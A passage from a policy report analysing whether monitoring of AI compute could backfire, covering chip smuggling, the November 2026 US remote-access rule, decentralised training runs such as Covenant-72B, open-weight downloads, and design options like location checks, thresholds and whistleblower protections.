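Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If "almost half" means 45% to 49%, and the lawful supply inside China is still about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, rented chips would add roughly 300,000 to 500,000 to the 660,000 smuggled ones. The lawful supply has surely grown since the end of 2025, so this range indicates only the likely order of magnitude. On the same assumptions as before, counting rented chips would raise the ban's leakage from 21% to between 30% and 36%.

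### The remote access rule

The rule of 19 November closes much of this lawful route. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. BIS gave no figure for the computing power involved, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

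The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second times the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations and about a year to reach the European one. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the developers of the largest models.

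China objected at once. A commerce ministry spokesperson threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry used that phrase to describe the restrictions. These statements came days before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so they may have been partly a negotiating position. Both ministries complained about lost trade and cooperation, but neither mentioned tracking.

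Some developers may already have a substitute for foreign computing. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents that show Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents.

The rule could increase smuggling, because developers who lose access to rented chips will have more reason to buy smuggled ones. Any who switch will be using chips for which American officials can't request records, as they could with rented ones, which is the kind of move the last of the four premises describes. Whether this loss of visibility outweighs the loss of computing power depends on how many of the rented chips smugglers can replace, which nobody can know yet because the rule is too new. A sharp rise in the Chinese markup after 17 February would be an early sign that demand was shifting to smuggled chips.

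Lawful businesses have already reacted to the prospect of restrictions. On 13 November, before BIS announced the rule, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that, according to banking executives, about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. Some of those projects may never have been intended for Chinese customers.

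The rule also offers an unusually good way to separate the effects of monitoring from those of restriction. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent as long as the exporter reports the sale. Chips for one data centre may therefore need a licence, while chips for another in the same Malaysian city need only a report. If orders fall at the first and hold up at the second, that would suggest buyers mind restriction much more than monitoring. American companies differ from local ones in other ways, and may gain customers their rivals lose, so researchers would also need to compare the two groups' orders from before the rule.

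## Distributed training and downloadable models: working without a large monitored cluster

Training a large model on smuggled or rented chips still requires a data centre. A developer could instead spread the training over many small sites or download a finished model. Distributed training is still expensive and has only worked at a small scale. Downloading is the more serious gap in monitoring large clusters because it is cheap and already common.

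### One owner or many

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many owners connect their chips over the internet, and no central body coordinates them.

Large companies already use distributed training, mainly because few places can supply enough electricity for one enormous site. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres about 1,000 km apart, at over 96% of the speed of the same number of chips in one place. These projects are not hidden. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, Microsoft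 reports that it laid about 120,000 miles of fibre in the United States in a year, much of it to link its AI sites.

Decentralised training is the greater worry for overseers, because it could in principle do without large sites, dedicated cables and a single responsible company.

### Why training needs fast links

Training proceeds in steps. At each step, every chip uses its own batch of text to work out how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange these changes, average them and start the next step from the same updated model. In a data centre this can happen several times a second. Over long distances, every extra connection adds a delay, and even the speed of light becomes a constraint, as Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

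Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen over home internet connections. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. If each change takes up 32 bits, and a participant has to send its own changes and receive the average, one update requires

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits

Uploading the data for one training update would take just over eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 million bits per second. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 updates, so at that rate the whole run would last more than 5,000 years.

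Developers can shorten this by exchanging changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before contacting the others. It then sends only the difference between its copy and the shared model it started from. The system averages the differences from all the sites and uses the result to update the shared model. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo worked with as many as 500 steps between exchanges and only a small loss of performance. In the example, that would cut 5,000 years to about 11.

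Developers can also compress what the sites exchange by sending only the largest changes and rounding them to a few bits. Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to its next message. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compressed each exchange by a factor of 146 and made one every 30 steps. Together these reduce traffic by a factor of 4,380 (30 × 146), which would cut the 5,000 years to about 15 months. In practice it would take longer, because each participant in their system also has to download the others' changes.

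### The price of spreading out

Sites that work alone drift apart, so averaging their results gives a worse model than the same number of operations in one place would. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer needs about 1.5 times as much to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase in the number of sites, N, costs another factor of 1.5, then

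penalty = 1.5^(log₈ N)

At 10,000 sites the penalty is about 6. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and it is based on a result for only eight sites.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) studies whether developers could evade compute thresholds and estimates that training across many sites at ordinary internet speeds costs about three times as much as training in one place. By the earlier reasoning, k would then be positive only if the developer became more than three times as dangerous per operation.

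At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1,000 times less than the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while leading models' training compute had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years, or five and a half by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can find enough chips to keep growing that fast.

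To judge how many chips they might find, Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects that pooled computing power:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for research on proteins, peaked at about 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. In 100 days that would come to 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different kind of work, so these operations are not directly comparable.
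- Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site capable of a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations, enough for a leading model in 2025.

Bitcoin attracted far more hardware than Folding@home because it pays participants. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, therefore argues that decentralised AI projects should pay contributors with a share in the finished model. But Bitcoin pays each miner automatically for work that is trivial to check. An AI project has to check that contributors trained on the data they were given, and then produce a model that people will pay for.

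### Decentralised and distributed runs in 2026

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B, finished by March 2026, as the largest collaborative decentralised training run to date. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a cryptocurrency network rewarded those who did. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were training 94.5% of the time.

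The table compares the model with two earlier decentralised ones and two trained in ordinary data centres. The compute estimates use the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Lidin and colleagues measured the scores.

| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
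|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

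Covenant-72B was trained on a little over half as much text as Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and roughly matched it on some tests. It did worse on others, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the developers used different data and training recipes. Still, the result is good evidence that decentralised training can produce a respectable model for its size, which was doubtful a year earlier.

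Covenant-72B is weaker evidence that decentralised training is catching up. It used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose developers reported their results in December 2024. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than growth among the leading developers. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give some reason to doubt that twentyfold growth is continuing.

Although the training ran over the internet, each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so the hardware alone probably cost each of them a few hundred thousand dollars. Participants may also have needed unusually fast connections. Lidin and colleagues report speeds of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. A compressed update to the 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed, yet the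 whole exchange took 70 seconds. The figures would be consistent if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times as fast.

Parameter counts can make a decentralised project look bigger than it is. Import AI (2025) reported that a system called DiLoCoX could train a 107-billion-parameter model over links of one gigabit per second. Six months later, Epoch AI did not include DiLoCoX among the largest runs by compute.

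Google DeepMind's newest system is of the single-owner kind. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that the training was more than 20 times as fast as conventional methods would have allowed. In simulations with eight data centres, the system needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198. In real experiments, its models averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

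*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a training system meant mainly to cope with chip failures. A central program merges updates from whichever groups of chips are ready instead of waiting for all of them. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million has a failure about every 13 seconds. In a simulation of such a cluster, a conventional system that could keep running without its failed chips did useful work 40% of the time, while a system divided into 16 groups did so 86% of the time.

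Douillard's announcement makes the advantage look larger by comparing 88% for the new system with 27% for the old. The paper's figures for 1.2 million chips show that the 27% is for a conventional system that can't work around failed chips. A conventional system that can work around them would reach 58%.

### Why developers spread out training

Google DeepMind's stated reasons are practical. Besides coping with failures, Douillard wants to use chips that would otherwise sit idle and to combine older chips with newer ones.

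Decentralised projects are interested in cheap computing but also have more political aims. Prime Intellect (2024), the company behind INTELLECT-1, promised "collectively-owned" models, and Fortune (2024) reported that its platform would pool surplus computing power from around the world. Nous Research, the company behind Consilience, describes its mission in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as "to open-source and distribute the world's best intelligence". Its partner LambdaClass wants to lower the cost of training and move control away from a few central actors (*Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*). Long's company, Pluralis Research, compares the large AI companies to Standard Oil and wants contributors to be able to profit.

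Academic researchers mostly want access to chips. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes how a team in Wisconsin trained models using spare computing time at 13 sites, because most scientists can't get exclusive use of a supercomputer.

None of these developers gives avoiding monitoring as a reason. Long's *Position Paper* (2024) comes closest, saying that decentralisation "circumvents centralized governance efforts", but it presents this as a consequence that needs discussion, not as a selling point. Long argues that decentralisation would reduce the overall risk because more people could see and influence what developers were building.

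The lack of such a motive is only weak evidence about how developers would respond to monitoring, because these projects have had almost nothing to avoid. Covenant-72B's training compute was about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the Californian one. A developer who wanted to evade oversight would also be unlikely to announce it.

The public projects are in some ways easier to observe than a company's private data centre. Covenant-72B's organisers published the model at several stages of training, and a public ledger recorded at least 70 participants. The ledger listed identifiers instead of names, so an overseer could see how much work was going on but not who was doing it, as with Bitcoin's ledger.

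Stopping a decentralised run might be harder than noticing it. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" because nobody can shut down a model alone if thousands of people in many countries hold parts of it. Authorities would have less control than they have over a single data centre, which is a reason to expect a positive k. But Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no project had yet become fully decentralised. Covenant-72B still relied on a validator to choose whose updates counted and on Cloudflare, an American company, to store them. Authorities could probably have interrupted the run by approaching either one.

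### Whether a few large owners are enough to watch

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) rejects the idea of governing AI as a distinct technology and writes that current efforts rest on "deeply flawed understandings" of digital technology. To him, "AI" is just a name for what a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software can do. In another version of the paper, he adds that large-scale machine learning has been part of the internet from the start and raised the same policy concerns then.

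Monitoring a particular kind of chip will miss most everyday machine learning, which runs on all sorts of machines. It is much less likely to miss the training of leading models, because that takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which have few owners.

Dean Ball makes a more specific objection in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024. Ball argues that people can also use any published threshold to work out how to stay under it. If cloud companies have to check only customers who rent enough compute to train a large model, a developer can avoid the check by using less than that in each of several places. Ball compares this to the War on Drugs and predicts that governments will drive AI development "into the dark" and end up with less control than they started with.

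Ball is claiming a backfire, but offers little evidence that evasion would lead to a worse outcome. The drug comparison doesn't show this either, because American methamphetamine controls had high leakage but researchers have not established that they made things worse overall. Ball also says it is unclear whether developers could ever split a leading model's training among different companies' data centres. Independent participants have since trained Covenant-72B together, which resolves part of that doubt, but they did so at a far smaller scale.

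Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of compute, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a leading model, even if they spread the work over many sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies could share information to catch a customer who split a training run among them. Barnett (2026) agrees in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but expects AI chips to spread more widely unless governments intervene. Kryś and colleagues add that large companies can quickly adopt any technique that improves decentralised training, so decentralised training is unlikely to end their lead.

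Ball and Heim mostly describe different developers. Ball says the leading companies are not the ones to worry about and asks what "some other actor" might do. Heim and Pilz show that the leading companies are easy to watch, which doesn't answer Ball's question. Whether that question matters depends on how dangerous a model far behind the leaders can be.

That danger could grow even if decentralised projects never catch up. Barnett cites estimates that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, it would take about 16 months to five years before a project the size of Covenant-72B could train a model as capable as one that now takes 10^26 operations. That range is too wide for planning, but many laws stay in force for more than five years.

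Changes in how companies train models could also weaken Heim and Pilz's case. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Transformer notes that this needs less communication between chips than earlier stages of training, and reinforcement learning has become a bigger part of training. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines generated attempts for INTELLECT-2, a decentralised reinforcement learning project. Kryś and colleagues report that the resulting model seemed to do worse in later tests than the model it started from, but they could not tell whether decentralisation was the cause.

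### Downloading a model instead of training one

Most people who want to use a capable AI model without being monitored have no reason to train one, because companies publish open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The best open-weight models are about a terabyte, which would take about a day and a half to download at the 60 megabits per second in Epoch AI's example.

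Kryś and colleagues point out that running a model for millions of users still requires specialised chips, usually in large data centres, which most people can't afford and overseers can find. So monitoring may still detect someone who runs thousands of copies of an open-weight model at once, but it will miss someone who runs a few.

The biggest open-weight models also took far more compute to train than any decentralised run. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3, which anyone can download, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly 40 times as many as Covenant-72B.

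When the most capable models are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's service or its partners', overseers and defenders get some warning before anyone can download an equivalent. Companies can use that time to test what the closed model can do and fix the software flaws it exposes. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, nobody can reliably withdraw it, because the developer can't delete other people's copies.

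A company that hosts a closed model can notice when a hacker abuses it and close the account, but a developer gets no record of what a hacker does with a downloaded model. If companies check their customers more strictly, some hackers will probably switch to open-weight models, and investigators will lose some information. Those hackers would also have weaker tools if the best models were still closed. Comparing how many attacks used each kind of model before and after a company tightened its checks would show how common switching is.

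Even if many hackers switched to downloadable models, that would not be evidence that monitoring chips or training runs displaces anyone, because people who were never going to train their own model have no reason to avoid a chip register or a compute threshold.

Monitoring can affect open-weight models while a developer is still training them. An overseer who knows about a large training run can ask for tests before the developer publishes the model. But many leading open-weight models come from China, where American and European officials can see little of the training and have no power to delay a release.

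Decentralised training would become more important if companies stopped publishing their models. In 2024, Long predicted that they would stop, because nobody can keep giving away something that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make. Two years later, companies in China and the United States still publish strong models. As long as they do, a small group that wants to avoid oversight can get a much better model by downloading one than by pooling its chips to train one.

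## Monitoring that gives actors reasons to stay

Nothing a chipmaker builds into its hardware will stop people from downloading models. But governments and chipmakers can influence how many developers leave a monitored data centre and how dangerous those developers become. In the earlier inequality, these are d and k, while q is the share who stop and e is the fraction by which monitoring cuts the harm of those who stay. Supporters of monitoring reply to the backfire argument that good design can keep d and k low. The designs they favour have reached different stages:

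| Design | Intended effect | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect less | Lower d | Regional location checks demonstrated; meters that protect secrets only proposed |
| Reward compliance | Lower d | Proposed for chips; in force for encrypted data |
| Cover the substitutes | Lower d and k | American rules in force; joint monitoring only proposed |
| Exempt small users | Lower d | In force |
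| Protect whistleblowers | Lower k, raise q | Bill through the US Senate |

### Collecting less

A developer has less reason to avoid a check that reveals little. Delay-based location checks can locate a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS describes the checks as a way for owners to prove claims about where their chips are, and says nobody could use them for invasive monitoring without the owner's cooperation.

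Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an even less intrusive version, in which machines in one installation regularly confirm that they are still together without revealing where they are. This would expose a dealer who sold off part of a shipment, but not one who moved all of it. Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers sometimes send 10,000 chips straight to a data centre. Transformer also reports a successful demonstration of the regional check on H100s, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks.

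Fleet Intelligence, the Nvidia software already in use, collects far more than a chip's region. When the software became generally available in May 2026, Nvidia said it tracks how busy each chip is, its power use, temperature and memory errors, and the state of its network links. This information goes to a service that Nvidia hosts. It does not include customers' data or code, but steady, heavy use of thousands of linked chips would suggest a large training run.

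The terms also changed quickly, and customers who suspected that the voluntary check would become compulsory were right. In December 2025 Nvidia presented the software as an optional service that customers would install and manage themselves. Less than a year later it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the announcement came a week after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and shortly before he was due to answer questions in Congress about China's access to the company's chips.

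A wary foreign government could confirm some of the software's limits. Nvidia publishes the source code of the program that gathers the data, and says the program can't change a chip's settings. Officials could read the code and record the data leaving their data centres. They could not rule out a hidden off switch in the chip's circuits or built-in software, but the same is true of Nvidia chips without location software.

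So the check adds little to the risk of remote shutdown, though it may draw attention to that risk. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) relays reports that Chinese regulators asked Nvidia for clarification while the software was still optional. The IAPS report would also give them grounds for suspicion, because it suggests that regulators could eventually slow down or disable chips whose location they can't verify.

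Joint inspection might reassure such a government more than published code does. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, says that rivals would need multilateral audits of hardware and software to be confident that there were no backdoors. It also suggests fitting existing machines with tamper-detecting meters. These would record power use and the traffic between chips but could not capture the computation itself, so a developer's trade secrets would be better protected. A government could also take apart or help design a power meter far more easily than it could examine an advanced processor.

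An overseer would learn more about training from such meters than from a location check, but they remain a proposal. Among the experts the Board cites, the most optimistic expect hardware checks between rival states to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think they are impossible.

An overseer who learns less can also do less to make the remaining developers safer. Suppose detailed usage records drive away developers responsible for 10% of the total harm and make the rest 5% less harmful. A regional check drives away developers responsible for only 4% of the harm, but makes the rest only 2% less harmful. If everyone driven away keeps developing elsewhere, the records increase total harm when the harm from those who move rises by more than 45%, and the regional check does so when it rises by more than 48%. These thresholds are nearly the same, but if moving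 doesn't change anyone's behaviour, the records prevent 4.5% of the total harm and the regional check prevents 1.9%.

### Rewarding compliance

Buyers might accept a check they dislike if it got them more chips. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), Burga proposed such a trade for countries that the US government only partly trusts, including Malaysia and India. Under the rules at the time, each firm in those countries could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. Burga would cut the limit to 200, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features such as location checks.

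That is a large reward for a firm that wants to train models. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 200 H100s would take about four years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations, while 1,700 would take less than six months.

However, the proposal rewards firms that accept the checks by tightening the rules for firms that refuse, which gives those that refuse a new reason to look for another supplier. Burga warns that blanket export restrictions push demand towards foreign chips, and a lower limit could do the same on a smaller scale. A government could instead keep the existing limit for unsecured chips and raise it for secured ones. Burga mentions this kind of option, but any flaw in the security features would then do more harm, because smugglers could obtain more chips than they can now.

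BIS has since rescinded most of the January 2025 rules on which Burga based these figures, as Morrison Foerster reports. The idea could still help under the November 2026 rule, because BIS could process licence applications faster if the chips carried a location check.

The most direct evidence that this would appeal to buyers comes from Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the company would "by all means" promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. He also complained that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But Rudometkin sells the hardware, and his customers may feel differently because the software would monitor them.

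Burga's main precedent is a 2016 rule that exempts sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypt it to a high standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard, and they advertise this. But customers want encryption because it protects their secrets, whereas a location check mostly serves the government.

Nvidia has reduced this problem by combining the check with features that operators want, such as warnings about failing parts and reports of idle chips, and by giving the software away. The operators already using it when Nvidia announced the new requirement had presumably chosen to install it. This shows some customers will accept monitoring in return for a useful product, though it doesn't show that most will.

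CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that a compulsory check probably could not keep buyers' trust. It cites the backlash against the Clipper chip and the fact that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because of Washington's control over the embedded software. It predicts that firms in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel would gain customers by appearing neutral, and favors voluntary verification that gives trusted firms easier access to American technology.

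Neither comparison fits well, because a developer that rejects Nvidia's chips has far fewer alternatives at the scale large training runs require. Most people could do without a Clipper telephone, and a country that rejects the F-35 can buy another modern fighter. Distrust probably matters more for smaller purchases, and for future ones once other suppliers have grown.

A reward also fails if the buyer's government won't let the buyer accept it. The licences Washington offered for China in January 2026 were a conditional bargain of this kind. Tang and Tran report that total shipments could reach half of what comparable American customers received. Beijing still held back most imports. Burga would not offer such a bargain to China or Russia anyway, because a determined state might defeat the security features.

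American companies often get better terms than foreign ones, both under the November rule and from Nvidia. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have let an American-headquartered company certify periodically that all its chips were accounted for, if it could show that it kept secure control of them. A practical reason is that American authorities can more easily punish an American company that lies. But a Malaysian company may conclude that good behaviour will never earn it the same treatment, which weakens its reason to stay.

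### Covering the substitutes

A developer gains nothing by changing suppliers if every supplier applies the same check. If supplier countries act together, d should fall because developers have fewer alternatives, and k should fall because those that still move get slower or more expensive chips.

The United States already achieves part of this alone, because TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. A new designer in France or Israel would probably need the same factories as Nvidia. American rules require chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when Washington has not approved or authorised the designer. The neutral suppliers that CSIS expects would therefore struggle to avoid American rules. Some chips still get past the rules, however.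 CSIS cites an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC.

These rules apply one country's restrictions to other countries' companies, which is part of why customers want independence from Washington. A jointly run scheme might cause less resentment, but it has only been proposed. In the version the UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines, developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies would confirm this notification before giving developers access to large amounts of compute. Governments could reserve that access for certified developers from participating countries, which would give developers a commercial reason to stay in the scheme.

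Such a scheme would need inspectors whom all the members trusted. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes how governments could, within about a year, start checking where chips are, who uses them and for what, and suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for later international agreements. Independent auditors could do some of this work, but no system for accrediting them exists yet. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a third party certified by BIS, part of the US Commerce Department, run the location servers. This would make the servers independent of the companies that sell the chips, but the Chinese government may not trust an operator certified by a US agency.

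China is the major producer most likely to stay out. If it did, its own developers could use all the chips Huawei makes, whatever the other supplier countries had agreed. The effect elsewhere would depend on how many chips China could spare. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, buyers abroad would get the equivalent of 88,000 H100s. That is less than 0.4% of the computing power Nvidia will sell this year, but it is enough for almost three clusters of 30,000, each large enough to reach California's threshold within months.

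This would matter more as Huawei's production grew. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, a tenth of Huawei's output would supply 40 to 60 such clusters. An agreement without China might therefore work well for a few years, which could be long enough to negotiate one that includes it.

Agreement among chip producers is not enough, because developers can rent chips in other countries. The countries that host data centres would also have to join and enforce the rules. The cryptocurrency rules are a discouraging precedent, since most jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law had taken no action under it.

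### Leaving small users alone

Thresholds exempt most people from monitoring, so they have no reason to avoid it. The November rule on remote access applies from about 750 H100s upward, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board would monitor only large training runs at first.

The measure neither increases nor reduces the harm that exempt users cause, so they cannot make it backfire. This suggests exempting a group if many of its members would otherwise leave and become more dangerous, or if monitoring would hardly change what they do. University researchers with a few dozen chips probably fit the second case.

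Thresholds do give actors a new way to avoid monitoring, by appearing small. Burga worried that under the old limit of 1,700 chips per firm, a smuggler could set up another firm within days for a few thousand dollars. The November rule partly addresses this by adding together the capacity of linked data centres.

Some dangerous work may also need little compute, such as training a specialised biological model or running a few copies of a downloaded one. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would also cover many harmless users.

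It may be better to monitor something other than computing that a dangerous project needs. Burga suggests applying conditional export rules to benchtop DNA synthesisers, machines that make genetic material to order. A project would need one of these machines, or a company that has one, to physically produce some harmful designs, however little computing it used to create them.

### Whistleblowers

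Employees can report things that no meter records, such as why a company bought its chips, who is really using them, or whether managers skipped a safety test. A developer can't escape this scrutiny by switching to Huawei, renting abroad or staying below a threshold, because it still needs staff. If the authorities can learn about a project after it has moved, k should be lower, and some developers may decide that a covert project isn't worth the risk.

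The main American proposal is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in May 2026. It still had to pass the House, according to Senator Rounds' office (*Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*). The bill would set up a BIS programme to receive reports of suspected export violations, keep informants' identities confidential, protect them from retaliation and pay them rewards (Rocco, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). Rocco's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed the bill.

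The two unnamed sources for The Information's report on Megaspeed spoke without a reward programme, which is some evidence that other insiders would come forward. But nobody has tested how much rewards would increase reporting in this industry, or how many of the extra reports would be true.

The bill would also leave gaps. It concerns export violations, so an employee could not use it to report a developer for concealing a dangerous training run on lawfully purchased chips. American law can offer little protection to an engineer in Shenzhen. And BIS, which lacks the resources for its existing checks, would have to investigate the tips. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in 2027, but Avellar thinks this would not fully cover the shortfall.

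If Congress passes both this bill and the Chip Security Act, BIS could compare them by counting how many tips led investigators to diverted chips and how many of those chips the location checks had already flagged.

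## Estimating when monitoring of AI would backfire

Some lessons from the drug, encryption and mining cases probably apply to AI, though we can't use those cases to estimate numbers for it. People get round a control most easily when someone is already selling a substitute. American laws restricting the cold medicines used to make methamphetamine lost most of their effect because Mexican methamphetamine was available instead. A later control on a cocaine-making chemical with fewer substitutes seems to have stayed effective for years.

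Markets also need time to adjust. Giommoni and colleagues found that the effects of methamphetamine controls typically lasted from four months to two years, and they conclude that no control works permanently. But they found no evidence that users switched to other drugs, so demand did not always go elsewhere. Moving can also make people easier to watch, as it probably did for Bitcoin miners who left China for the United States.

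### Comparing the cases with AI compute

How far these lessons apply depends on how easily people can copy, make, hide or replace the thing under control.

| | Methamphetamine precursors | Encryption software | Bitcoin mining | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Full price of a new batch | Almost nothing | Full price of a new machine | Full price of a new chip, but almost nothing for a trained model |
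| Number of suppliers | Few wholesalers, many pharmacies | Hundreds | Three main makers of machines | A few chip designers, mostly using one manufacturer |
| Smallest useful scale | A home laboratory making two ounces | One copy | One machine | A few chips to run a model, about 30,000 to reach 10^26 FLOP in three months |
| Ease of detection | Police find an unknown share of laboratories | Very hard | Total visible, locations often hidden | Good above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, poor below |
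| Price penalty of the alternative | Little or none for users | Often none | Probably small where power is cheap | 1.5 to 2 times for smuggled chips, about 3 times for training over the internet |
| State backing | Little, apart from corrupt officials | Major powers made their own | Some local officials tolerate it | Strong in China |

The two-ounce figure comes from NIDA, the US government's drug research institute, which reports that most American production now happens in laboratories of that size or smaller. Bitcoinist's *China’s Bitcoin Mining Isn’t Dead* names the three machine makers as Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan.

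The detection limit for AI comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how well an international agreement could find hidden chips. It cites a program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. There are also far more small sites to check. The paper cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go unnoticed.

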